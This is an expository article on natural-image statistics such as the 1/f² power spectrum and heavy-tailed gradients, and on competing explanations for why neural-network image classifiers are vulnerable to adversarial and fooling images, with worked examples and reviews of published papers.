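# Natural-image statistics and adversarial examples: do neural networks fail because they never learned what photographs look like?

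## What is regular about photographs, and what are adversarial and fooling images?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered photograph, chosen to make a machine-learning model err even though people see no relevant change. A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but that a neural network assigns to a class, such as "lion" or "motorcycle", with high confidence. Both defeat networks that classify ordinary photographs well. One of several proposed explanations is that photographs fill a tiny, statistically regular part of the space of possible images, adversarial and fooling images lie outside that part, and training only on photographs does not teach a network to detect the difference.

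Testing this idea requires knowing what photographs have in common. Engineers began measuring these regularities, now called natural-image statistics, in the 1950s for television transmission. Vision scientists took up the subject in the 1980s to learn which signals eyes and brains have to handle.

### An image as a point in a large space

Every greyscale image 256 pixels wide and 256 pixels high is a list of 65,536 brightness values, so it is a vector, or a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. If a computer chooses each value at random, independently of the rest, the resulting image looks like the static on an untuned television. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, a review of the early work, remarks that random drawing practically never produces even a tree. He compares the distribution of natural images to beer foam, in which a thin mesh of liquid runs through the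 whole glass but takes up almost none of its volume.

A complete description of natural images would be a function p(x) giving the probability of every image x, which is one form of natural-image prior. Nobody can tabulate such a function from examples. There are 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible images of even 4 × 4 pixels with 16 grey levels, and Ruderman points out that an estimate would need many times that number of samples. So researchers measure partial descriptions instead.

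The simplest useful statistic is the covariance between pairs of pixels, which measures how strongly the brightness of one pixel goes with the brightness of another. In a random vector, knowing one pixel doesn't help in guessing the next. In Ruderman's woodland photographs, guessing a pixel from the one directly above or below gave a typical error nearly 70% as large as guessing with no information. Using all eight neighbours reduced this to about 50%, and adding the next ring of pixels reduced it to 45%. People do better still. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, describe a 1987 experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked subjects to fill in missing pixels in images with 16 grey levels. From their success rate, he estimated that each pixel, nominally 4 bits, carried only about 1.4 bits of new information.

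The covariance between pixels determines how much photographs vary along each direction in image space. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Photographs then have a variance of 1.9 along the direction that brightens both pixels, (1, 1)/√2, and 0.1 along the direction that brightens one and darkens the other, (1, −1)/√2. The second is a low-variance direction, a pattern of pixel changes along which photographs differ little. For a full-sized image with covariance matrix C, the variance along any unit vector v is vᵀCv. The eigenvectors of C, called the principal components, are perpendicular directions that can be ordered from most variable to least.

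For photographs these eigenvectors have a simple form, thanks to translation invariance. In a large and varied collection, the covariance of two pixels depends on the displacement between them and hardly at all on where in the frame the pair lies. Take a single row of N pixels, join its ends into a ring so that there are no borders to worry about, and write c(d) for the covariance at displacement d. Now multiply the covariance matrix by a wave whose value at pixel n is e^(2πikn/N), which completes k cycles along the row. At pixel m the product is

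Σₙ c(m − n) e^(2πikn/N) = e^(2πikm/N) · Σ_d c(d) e^(−2πikd/N).

The right-hand side is the original wave times a number that does not depend on m, so the wave is an eigenvector and the number is the variance of photographs along it. As a function of k, this variance is the power spectrum, which measures how much of the images' variation lies at each spatial frequency, from broad shading at low frequencies to fine detail at high ones. The same argument works in two dimensions.

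Real photographs have borders, so the result is only approximate for them. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, state it as a limit for large images and then check it on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Across 50,000 images, the squared strengths of 32 randomly chosen waves were close to uncorrelated, even though the images are small. The shape of the power spectrum then determines which directions count as low-variance.

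### The 1/f² law

In photographs, power falls steeply with spatial frequency, whereas white noise has a flat spectrum. Ruderman traces the finding to a 1957 paper by Deriugin, who measured television signals. Others rediscovered it in 1978, and two separate groups did so again in 1987. The usual reference is now one of the 1987 papers, Field's *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*. Field took six photographs in England and Greece with no buildings or roads in them, digitised them and corrected for the blur of the lens and film. Averaged over all orientations, the amplitude in each picture fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency. Power is amplitude squared, so it fell roughly as 1/f².

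Six pictures are a thin basis for a law, and Field did not present them as a representative sample. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, used 70 photographs from the woods of New Jersey in springtime: trees, rocks, hillside and a stream. They took 45 of them with a short lens that covered 15 degrees of the visual field and 25 with a long lens that covered about 3 degrees, and worked with the logarithm of brightness. The spectra from the two lenses overlapped on a single line over about 2.5 decades of frequency, a factor of roughly 300. They fitted it with

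S(k) = A/k^(2−η), η = 0.19 ± 0.01,

where S is power, k is spatial frequency in cycles per degree and A sets the overall contrast. In these woods, then, power fell as about 1/k^1.81. The exponent varies with the setting. Ruderman gives η ≈ −0.3 for pictures of a beach, which means a steeper fall of about 1/k^2.3, and Field expected a field of grass or the night sky to break the pattern altogether. "1/f²" describes an average over scenes.

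The usual explanation for the power law is scale invariance. Objects appear at every distance, so a collection of pictures should have the same statistics after zooming in or out, and only a power law keeps its shape when the frequency axis stretches. Field also showed that with an exponent of 2, each doubling of frequency adds the same total power. The number of waves near frequency f in a two-dimensional image grows in proportion to f, so the power between f and 2f is the integral of (1/f²) · 2πf, which equals 2π ln 2 wherever the band starts. Each successive doubling spreads that power over four times as many waves.

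Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe a later model of Ruderman's that produces such scaling from objects alone. In the model, someone walks over an infinite plane and drops cardboard cut-outs of random sizes at random places, each painted a random grey, and lets them cover one another. If the apparent sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law, so do the pixel correlations. Batterman and Woodward also report that η moved only from 0.19 to 0.20 when Ruderman turned every pixel in the woodland images either black or white, which suggests that the details of brightness matter little.

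The image datasets used to train and test networks show a similar decline. Batterman and Woodward draw on measurements by Levi and Oz, who computed the covariance matrices of several datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and ranked the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Over most of the ranking, the i-th eigenvalue fell as i^(−1−α), with α no greater than 1/2, whereas the eigenvalues for uncorrelated noise stayed flat. This law is closely related to the one for the spectrum, because the number of waves below frequency f grows as f². A spectrum of exactly 1/f² therefore gives eigenvalues that fall as 1/i, the case α = 0.

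An example shows how lopsided this makes image space. A photograph has a power of 1 at one cycle per image, and its power falls as 1/f². We then add noise with a flat spectrum, so the noise has a power of 0.01 at every frequency.

| Cycles per image | Photograph's power | Noise power | Noise ÷ photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
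| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.01 | 2.56 |
| 64 | 0.00024 | 0.01 | 41 |

The photograph's power falls 256-fold between 1 and 16 cycles, so noise that is negligible in the broad shading has 2.56 times the photograph's power in the finer detail. The ratio at 16 cycles would be about 1.5 with the woodland exponent of 1.81 and about 5.9 with the beach exponent of 2.3.

Noise as strong as in this example would be obvious as grain, because so many high-frequency waves carry it. The example therefore doesn't model an invisible change. In general, if flat noise has a fraction r of the photograph's power at one cycle, it has r·f² times the photograph's power at frequency f, and overtakes it at f = 1/√r. If r is small enough, that crossing lies beyond the finest detail the pixels can hold, and the noise stays weaker than the photograph everywhere. But at any strength, an evenly spread disturbance is largest in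 the fine detail, relative to how much photographs vary there.

### What the spectrum leaves out

A photograph is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The power spectrum records only the amplitudes. If we split a photograph of a pale fence post against a dark hedge into waves, shift each wave by a random amount without changing its amplitude, and add them up again, the new image has exactly the same power spectrum. But it looks like cloud or smoke, with no visible post or hedge.

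In a similar experiment, Simoncelli and Olshausen generated random waves with the average spectrum of natural images and got a picture without edges or contours. They also did the reverse, flattening the spectrum of a real photograph until all frequencies had equal power, and the lines and outlines were still easy to see. Matching the spectrum of natural images is therefore not enough to make an image natural, nor is it necessary for recognizing what the image depicts.

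Edges depend on phase because they need many waves to line up. The sum sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + … forms a sharp step where all its terms cross zero together, and shifting the terms relative to one another destroys the step. The amplitudes in this sum fall as 1/f and the power as 1/f², which is why some researchers have suspected that edges are the source of the law. Simple tests can easily miss the alignment. Torralba and Weiss found that most individual wave coefficients in CIFAR-10 follow a bell curve, and that the covariances of the squared coefficients are much like those of random-phase noise, although the two sets of images look nothing alike. They differ in the relations among larger groups of waves.

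Local measurements reveal it more readily. Ruderman and Bialek averaged the contrast of their woodland images over blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels. After rescaling, the averages had the same distribution at every block size, with extreme values far more common than in a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If the pixel values had been independent, averages of about a thousand of them would have been almost perfectly Gaussian. Brightness gradients behaved the same way, with too many steep ones and, as Ruderman adds, too many nearly flat patches for a Gaussian. When Ruderman and Bialek passed the images through a small filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels, the distribution of outputs had exponential tails over nearly four orders of magnitude in probability. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. In photographs, this means that brightness changes little in most places and sharply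 in a few, typically at edges.

Busy areas of a photograph also tend to cluster. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe pairs of filters at neighbouring positions whose outputs are uncorrelated but far from independent, because when one output is large, whether positive or negative, the other varies more widely. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) found this dependence in a wide variety of natural images but not in white noise. Ruderman and Bialek compare it to the loud and quiet passages of a piece of music. When they divided each pixel's difference from its local average by the local amount of variation, the heavy tails nearly disappeared.

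A Gaussian distribution can have any power spectrum, so the power law is not evidence for these higher-order regularities. Ruderman says explicitly that the spectrum alone cannot settle whether images are Gaussian, yet Batterman and Woodward treat the woodland value of η as a sign of non-Gaussian structure. They also take the gap between real datasets and uncorrelated noise to show that classification needs statistics beyond means and covariances, but Levi and Oz found the same scaling as in the real datasets in artificial Gaussian data with built-in correlations. Batterman and Woodward may well be right that telling dogs from cats takes correlations among more than two pixels at a time, but covariance spectra cannot establish it.

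People summarize these constraints by saying that natural images have low intrinsic dimension, or lie near a manifold, which is a thin, curved region with far fewer independent directions of movement than the space around it. This is partly a convenient fiction, since nobody can specify the region's exact boundary, and Ruderman's foam illustrates sparseness but doesn't measure dimension. Still, it is useful to call a change to an image on-manifold if the result is still a plausible photograph, and off-manifold if it is not. For example, moving the fence post one pixel to the left is on-manifold, but adding faint static to the picture is off-manifold.

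The example of the post also shows that "off-manifold" and "high-frequency" mean different things. Shifting a sharp edge changes a lot of fine detail, in directions along which photographs vary little on average, but the result is still a good photograph. Principal components describe the whole collection of photographs with a single ellipsoid, which cannot capture the curves of the region that photographs occupy.

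### Attacks, budgets and robustness

The definition of an adversarial example has to limit how much the attacker may change the image, because replacing a photograph of a lion with one of a library would also change the classifier's answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and a norm measures the size of the change. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, changing all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image by 1/255 of the brightness range is invisible to the eye and is the smallest possible change under the maximum norm, but its Euclidean length is about 1, the same as turning a single pixel from black to white.

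Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap attack within a maximum-norm budget, the fast gradient sign method. Let J(x, y) be the cost that training tries to lower, which is high when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

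x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

With ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit image can store, the perturbation changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε was much larger, at 0.25, but people could still read the digits easily. One network that misclassified under 2% of the unaltered digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

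Adversarial training is the most direct countermeasure. It involves generating adversarial examples against the current network, labeling them correctly and training on them, then repeating the process as the network changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, with equal weight on clean and altered digits, the error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2% or more, depending on the type of noise. Random changes to the pixels have no particular alignment with the network's gradient, so their effects on the output tend to cancel, whereas the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up.

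Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks anyone has tried within the budget. The adversarially trained digit network got 82.1% right against one attack that takes little compute. That figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack within the same budget could lower it. Evaluators therefore test a proposed defence with adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of how the defence works.

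Fooling images do not start from a photograph, so no budget limits how far they can differ from one. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by repeatedly mutating them at random and keeping those that a network scored highest for some class. The network, which had been trained on 1.3 million photographs, assigned some of the resulting images to familiar classes with at least 99.6% confidence. Some of these were plain static, and others were regular patterns of stripes and shapes. The static is off-manifold by any standard. It is harder to tell whether an adversarial example is off-manifold, because the definition requires only a small change and a wrong answer, and the altered picture may or may not still be a plausible photograph.

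The networks in these experiments are discriminative models, which represent only p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. A generative model also represents p(x), the probability of the image itself. Static shows the difference between these two quantities most clearly. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, lion and library, and an array of static has a joint probability of 9 × 10^(−5000) with "lion" and 1 × 10^(−5000) with "library". No camera will ever produce this image. But p(lion|x) is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if both exponents were −50,000. The division cancels the information that the input is not a photograph, so a confident label from a discriminative model is no evidence that the image is natural.

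## Why might training on photographs leave a network blind to their regularities?

A network that represents only p(y|x) could still avoid being confident about static by giving every label the same probability whenever an input lacks the statistics of a photograph. The blindness argument explains why training on photographs alone doesn't produce a network that does this.

Photographs of lions and photographs of libraries both have a falling power spectrum, so checking for it doesn't help a network tell them apart. The same holds for correlated neighbouring pixels, heavy-tailed gradients and anything else that all photographs share. A property with the same value in every training example carries no information about the label, so a network can reach the lowest possible training loss without any unit that detects when a regularity is missing.

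Nor does the loss constrain the output elsewhere. Training minimises an average,

L(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

over N photographs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, where ℓ is the cost of a single answer. The formula contains the values of f at those photographs and nowhere else. If a function g matches f on every photograph but differs on all other arrays of pixels, f and g have the same training loss. They also have the same accuracy on a test set of new photographs, so ordinary evaluation cannot tell them apart. An attacker, who may submit any array, can.

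Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this argument in 2014. They compared the classifiers of the time to a Potemkin village, a facade that works on naturally occurring data but is exposed as fake on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution. They also shifted an image of a handwritten 4 both ways along the direction of their gradient-sign attack. The network classified it correctly only in a narrow interval around the original image. Further out, the wrong answers were stable and the scores grew increasingly extreme.

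Nguyen and colleagues contrast discriminative models with generative ones. A discriminative model divides all of image space among its labels, so the region it labels "lion" may be far larger than the part that lion photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a high-confidence label even if it is far from any lion photograph. A generative model also estimates p(x), the probability of the image itself, so users could discount the label when p(x) is low. This was their leading hypothesis, but they could not test it because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet, the photograph collection they used.

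However, an undetermined output may be harmless. Suppose a classifier's score doesn't depend at all on certain directions in which photographs never vary. An attacker gains nothing from small changes along them. But if the attacker adds an enormous disturbance in those directions to a photograph of a lion, until nobody can see the lion, the classifier still labels it "lion" with the same confidence. Indifference to unnatural directions is therefore enough for fooling images, but adversarial examples need a strong response to small changes, which blindness doesn't explain. That response could come from the random numbers with which training starts, as in the ignored-direction account, or from faint but real information about the label, as in the small-signal account.

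### Leftover random weights

The ignored-direction account is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, which computes a score s = w·x + b and chooses between the labels y = +1 and y = −1 by the sign of s. Subtract the average photograph from every image, so that a direction in which photographs do not vary is one in which every training image has the value 0. If the loss on each image is ℓ(ys), its gradient with respect to the weights is

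∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′(yᵢsᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ.

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training images, and gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it from the weights w at every step. After any number of steps, w therefore equals the initial weights plus some combination of training images. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the images, its dot product with that combination is 0, so training does not change v·w.

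Suppose there are 3,000 such directions, all perpendicular to one another, and the initial weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02. Their average size is then 0.02 × √(2/π), or about 0.016. An attacker who knows the weights changes the image by 0.05 in each direction, choosing each sign to lower the score. This lowers the score by 3,000 × 0.05 × 0.016, or about 2.4. A photograph that scored 2 now scores −0.4, and with the usual logistic conversion, the probability of its correct label falls from 0.88 to 0.40. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.02 × √3,000 ≈ 0.055, about 44 times smaller.

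This example avoids an objection to the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues preferred. They pointed out that if n weights have average size m, changing every pixel by ε to match the sign of its weight shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the image's own score w·x is also a sum over n pixels, so it grows too. They trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again after enlarging the digits to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them on 99% of test digits looked equally strong. But photographs contribute nothing to the score in directions where their value is always 0, so adding more of these directions increases the attacker's shift without changing the natural score.

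Photographs may have no directions with exactly zero variance, because a camera adds some noise everywhere and a 1/f² spectrum makes the variance of fine detail small but not zero. Images of handwritten digits do have such directions, since their corners are always blank.

### Large weights on faint signals

Once photographs vary even slightly along a direction, that variation may help to predict the label. Suppose each feature xⱼ has a Gaussian distribution with mean +μⱼ in one class and −μⱼ in the other, with the same standard deviation σⱼ in both. If the features are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, the log odds of the positive class are

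Σⱼ [(xⱼ + μⱼ)² − (xⱼ − μⱼ)²] / (2σⱼ²) = 2 Σⱼ (μⱼ/σⱼ²) xⱼ.

The best possible classifier therefore weights each feature in proportion to μⱼ/σⱼ². The factor of 2 scales every weight alike and can be dropped.

Suppose a coarse feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fine feature has class means of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. If each feature's weight is its positive-class mean divided by its variance, the coarse feature gets a weight of 1 and the fine feature a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. At the mean of the positive class, the score is 1 × 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. An attacker can bring the score to zero by shifting the fine feature by 0.02 or the coarse feature by 2, a hundred times as far.

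The weight of 100 is justified. Either feature alone gives 84% accuracy and the two together give 92%, so dropping the fine feature would lose 8 percentage points. The attack may also stay within the natural region. It moves the fine feature from 0.01 to −0.01, the average for the other class, and about 2% of unaltered images in the original class have a value at least that low. By contrast, a step along a direction in which photographs never vary always leaves the region they occupy.

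The derivation assumes that training finds every useful signal, but real networks miss some. Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, hid the label inside CIFAR-10 images in six ways, for example by writing the class number faintly into one fixed pixel, or by adding a thousandth of that number to the image's mean. A 56-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, reached 84.9% accuracy on the original images and did no better with any of the six signals added. Much simpler models, trained on a quarter of the data, reached 100% on five of the signals and 98.4% on the other. The convolutional network easily learned the single-pixel signal when the rest of the image was blank. Hoffer and colleagues attribute the failures to such networks averaging over many positions and concentrating on local detail. The small-signal account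 could still hold, but only for signals that suit these networks, such as the texture of fur, which repeats across a photograph in a form that small filters can detect.

Leftover and learned weights can also occur in the same classifier. If we train a linear classifier by gradient descent on squared error, with step size η, its weight along a principal component of variance λ after t steps is

wₜ = w* + (1 − ηλ)ᵗ (w₀ − w*),

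where w₀ is the initial weight and w* the weight that minimises the loss. Under the 1/f² law the power at 64 cycles per image is 1/4,096 of the power at one cycle. Let λ be 1 at one cycle and η be 0.1. After 1,000 steps practically nothing remains of the initial weight at one cycle, but 98% of it remains at 64 cycles. After 100,000 steps 9% remains there. The same weight on fine detail is thus mostly random early in training and mostly learned later on.

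### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin describe both cases with the same geometry. The boundary of a linear classifier is the flat surface where the score is 0, perpendicular to the weight vector. They compare it with the boundary of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. The deviation angle δ is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. If the linear classifier's boundary passes midway between the two class averages, which lie 2D apart, each average is D cos δ from the boundary. When δ is 0, the shortest path across the boundary leads straight towards the other class. As δ approaches a right angle, the distance shrinks towards 0, and the shortest path across no longer makes the image look like the other class.

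Such a tilt can cost almost no accuracy. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with variance v₁ along the original weight direction and a much smaller variance v₂ along the direction of tilt. Turning the weight vector from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of a fraction

(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)], r = √(v₂/v₁)

of the images. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which v₂ is a millionth of v₁ and the tilt goes from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the labels change. If the original weight direction joins the two class averages, though, their distance from the boundary falls from 0.99D to 0.16D. When v₂ is exactly 0, no label changes at all.

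They tested whether training tilts boundaries this way by returning to the 3s and 7s with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between the classes. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits how closely it fits the training data. The deviation angle was about 4° under the strongest of seven penalties and about 83° under a weak one. As the penalty weakened, the tilt at first improved accuracy, as the small-signal account predicts, and test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. With weaker penalties, the weights came to look like high-frequency noise and the attacks became barely visible. Training error went towards zero while test error rose, because the classifier was overfitting to accidents of the training digits.

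The boundary never tilted along directions with no variance. Tanay and Griffin explain that overfitting requires some variance. The result also follows from the classifier's penalty, which makes the solution a combination of training images and leaves no random component. The experiment therefore cannot test the ignored-direction account, which depends on initial weights.

Regularisation worked only on raw pixel values. In one variant, Tanay and Griffin first applied whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance. The penalty then applied to the weights on the rescaled components, where a weight of 1 on a component with an original standard deviation of 0.001 equals a weight of 1,000 on the original image. The test error was only 1.5%, yet a change of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the label, partly because rounding errors had given slight variance to components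 that should have had none. When they rescaled each pixel separately, changes near the edge of the frame altered the label without changing the digit. A penalty on weights therefore needn't limit sensitivity to pixels, and the same problem could arise in the inner layers of a deep network.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting causes a curved version of the tilt in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes this tilt. The loss gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt, both the gradient and the perturbations would point along the image manifold.

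Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a curved boundary might develop. Early in training, an initially random boundary quickly moves very close to the image manifold, which they call clinging. Training then slowly pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training example ends up on its correct side. If the cats and dogs are points scattered over a sheet of paper, the boundary is a second sheet in almost the same place, dipping just below every cat and rising just above every dog. Moving a cat a short way straight down takes it across the boundary but no closer to any dog. According to the model, this is why perturbations are so small and look like random noise instead of the target class. Shamir and colleagues report support for the model from experiments on synthetic and natural datasets.

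The depth of a dimple, meaning the distance from the paper to the boundary, is roughly |N|/g, where N is the score at a point on the paper and g is the rate at which the score changes per unit of height. In the example with 3,000 directions, g is the length of the leftover weight vector, 0.02 × √3,000 ≈ 1.1, so a photograph with a score of 2 is about 1.8 from the boundary. Raising the photographs' scores deepens the dimples, but a steep slope keeps them shallow.

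### A proof for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the slope is steep in one restricted case. Their network has m hidden units, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise (a ReLU):

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The inputs have d dimensions, but the training data lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Each wᵢ starts as a Gaussian vector whose entries have variance 1/d, and the output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m. The gradient for wᵢ is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate unit i, so, as with the linear classifier, the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the data subspace keeps its initial value.

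At a point where k of the units are active, the slope perpendicular to the data is at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and half the dimensions are empty, this comes to 0.35. A steep slope doesn't guarantee that the label will change, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a specific direction. To lower a positive score, they add up the leftover weights of all the units with negative output weights and subtract those of all the units with positive ones. A step this way raises the input of every unit that pulls the score down and doesn't raise the input of any that pushes it up. The direction depends only on the network, so one universal direction, followed forwards or backwards, can flip the label of any point in the data subspace. The required step is at most

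8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label.

The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, this allows at most 8 hidden units even if nearly every dimension is empty. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique. The bound on the step is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and opposed to the label, and half the dimensions are empty, the bound for a score of 1 allows a step of length 64. That is longer than the image itself, which has a length of about 55 if its entries are around 1. The guarantee becomes useful only in much higher dimensions, because the length of the data grows as √d and the score at the hardest training points grows more slowly.

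The same analysis suggests two remedies. Starting with smaller weights reduces the slope in proportion. L2 regularisation shrinks the leftover part by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The training images contribute no gradient to counteract this shrinkage. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 37% of the leftover part remains after 20,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. The shift of 2.4 in the linear example would fall to about 0.9 and then to 0.02.

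Melamed and colleagues tested how the size of the initial weights affects three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. When the first layer started with smaller weights, both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data needed larger changes. Attacks within the data subspace worked about as well as before. In a five-layer network trained on seven points along a line, both smaller initial weights and regularisation moved the decision boundary away from the data.

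All these datasets are flat by construction. In CIFAR-10, 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance, but the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%, so those directions aren't empty. Photographs also lie on a curved region. If we slide a fence post across the frame one pixel at a time, the pictures form a one-dimensional path that spans many dimensions. A direction perpendicular to the path at one picture may not be perpendicular to it further along, and if it isn't, training on the later pictures changes the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues left open the question of when small perpendicular adversarial perturbations exist for data on curved manifolds.

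### An argument from the 1/f² law

Dube (2018) claims a more direct connection with natural-image statistics. According to a theorem in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, the 1/f² law makes the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example shrink to zero as resolution increases.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is just below its surface. In a ball of radius R in n dimensions, a share (r/R)ⁿ of the volume lies within a distance r of the centre, and the average distance from a point in the ball to the surface is R/(n + 1). That is R/3 for a disc and R/3,073 for a ball with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image. Dube applies this to the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class, using the ball as the worst case for regions of other shapes. The spectrum limits R. Dube assumes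 that each doubling of resolution adds half or a quarter as much power per pixel as the doubling before. Total power per pixel then levels off, so R grows only as √n and the average distance falls roughly as 1/√n.

The argument hardly depends on the 1/f² law. Dube gives a separate proof of the same result based on the limited range of pixel values, and white noise of constant contrast would also give an R proportional to √n. The sum over resolutions is doubtful as well. In two dimensions, a 1/f² spectrum has equal power in every doubling of frequency, as Field calculated, so the amount added at each resolution doesn't shrink. R would then grow as √(n log n). The average distance would still go to zero, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the shape of the spectrum.

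A more serious problem is that Dube's theorem averages over points drawn uniformly from the accepted region, while photographs occupy almost none of its volume, as Dube argues elsewhere in the same paper. Photographs could therefore lie deep inside the region even if nearly all its other points lie near the surface. Dube also assumes that the accepted region is bounded, fills all n dimensions and has about the same radius as the true class, but fooling images suggest that accepted regions extend much further. Dube concedes that letting n grow without limit is wrong if an image class has a fixed number of underlying dimensions.

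Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits provide a rough check of the 1/√n rule. Under that rule, going from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels should have cut the change needed to cross the decision boundary to about a seventh. Instead, the Euclidean length of that change rose from 4.6 to 31, which shows that more pixels don't in themselves bring the boundary closer. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a linear classifier's class regions are unbounded and enlarging a digit adds no real detail.

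### Predictions that separate the two accounts

| Test | Ignored-direction account | Small-signal account |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from new random weights | The effective perturbations change | They stay much the same |
| Try a perturbation on another network | It rarely works, unless the networks share initial weights | It often works, and often gives the same wrong label |
| Look for label information in perturbations | There is none beyond the one network | Other networks can learn the class from them |
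| Shrink the initial weights or add regularisation | Vulnerability falls at no cost in accuracy | Initial weights matter little, and regularisation costs accuracy |
| Add noise or negative examples in low-variance directions | Vulnerability falls at no cost in accuracy | Noise helps at a cost in accuracy, and negative examples leave the signal useful |

Judging by the worked examples, attacks that exploit learned weights should transfer between networks much better than attacks that exploit leftover weights. An attack matched to one network's 3,000 leftover weights shifts that network's score by 2.4. A second network with independent initial weights has unrelated signs in those directions, so the same attack typically shifts its score by only 0.055. In the example with coarse and fine features, both networks learn the weight of 100, so the same shift of 0.02 cancels both scores.

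Early results on transfer favour learned weights as the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network on MNIST and gave the altered digits to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that different networks learn similar weights because they generalise from the same kind of data. They also note that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on separate sets of images, which overfitting to accidents of one training set would not easily explain. Fooling images transfer less completely. Nguyen and colleagues found that two networks differing only in their initial weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the fooling images evolved for ImageNet and 46.0% of those evolved for MNIST. Transfer alone is not decisive, since two networks with the same architecture might respond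 alike to unnatural inputs without having learned any real signal there. Experiments on non-robust features, which predict the label but reverse under small perturbations, test for the label information directly.

Adding noise to the training images has different effects in the two examples. If the noise varies the images along a previously empty direction without changing their labels, a weight there only adds error, so training drives it towards zero without reducing accuracy on clean photographs. In the small-signal example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the fine feature lowers its best weight from 100 to 0.01/(0.0001 + 0.0004) = 20. The attacker then has to shift the feature by 0.06 instead of 0.02, but accuracy on clean images drops from 92% to 88%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with noise, and its error under attack barely fell, which is evidence against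 leftover weights being its main weakness.

Correcting leftover weights would take many negative examples, which are unnatural images with their own label. In a linear classifier, each new image adds at most one dimension to the span of the training data, so covering 3,000 empty directions takes at least 3,000 images. On the small-signal account, even complete coverage would not be enough, because the fine feature would still help distinguish classes of photographs.

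## What do fooling images show about the inputs a network accepts?

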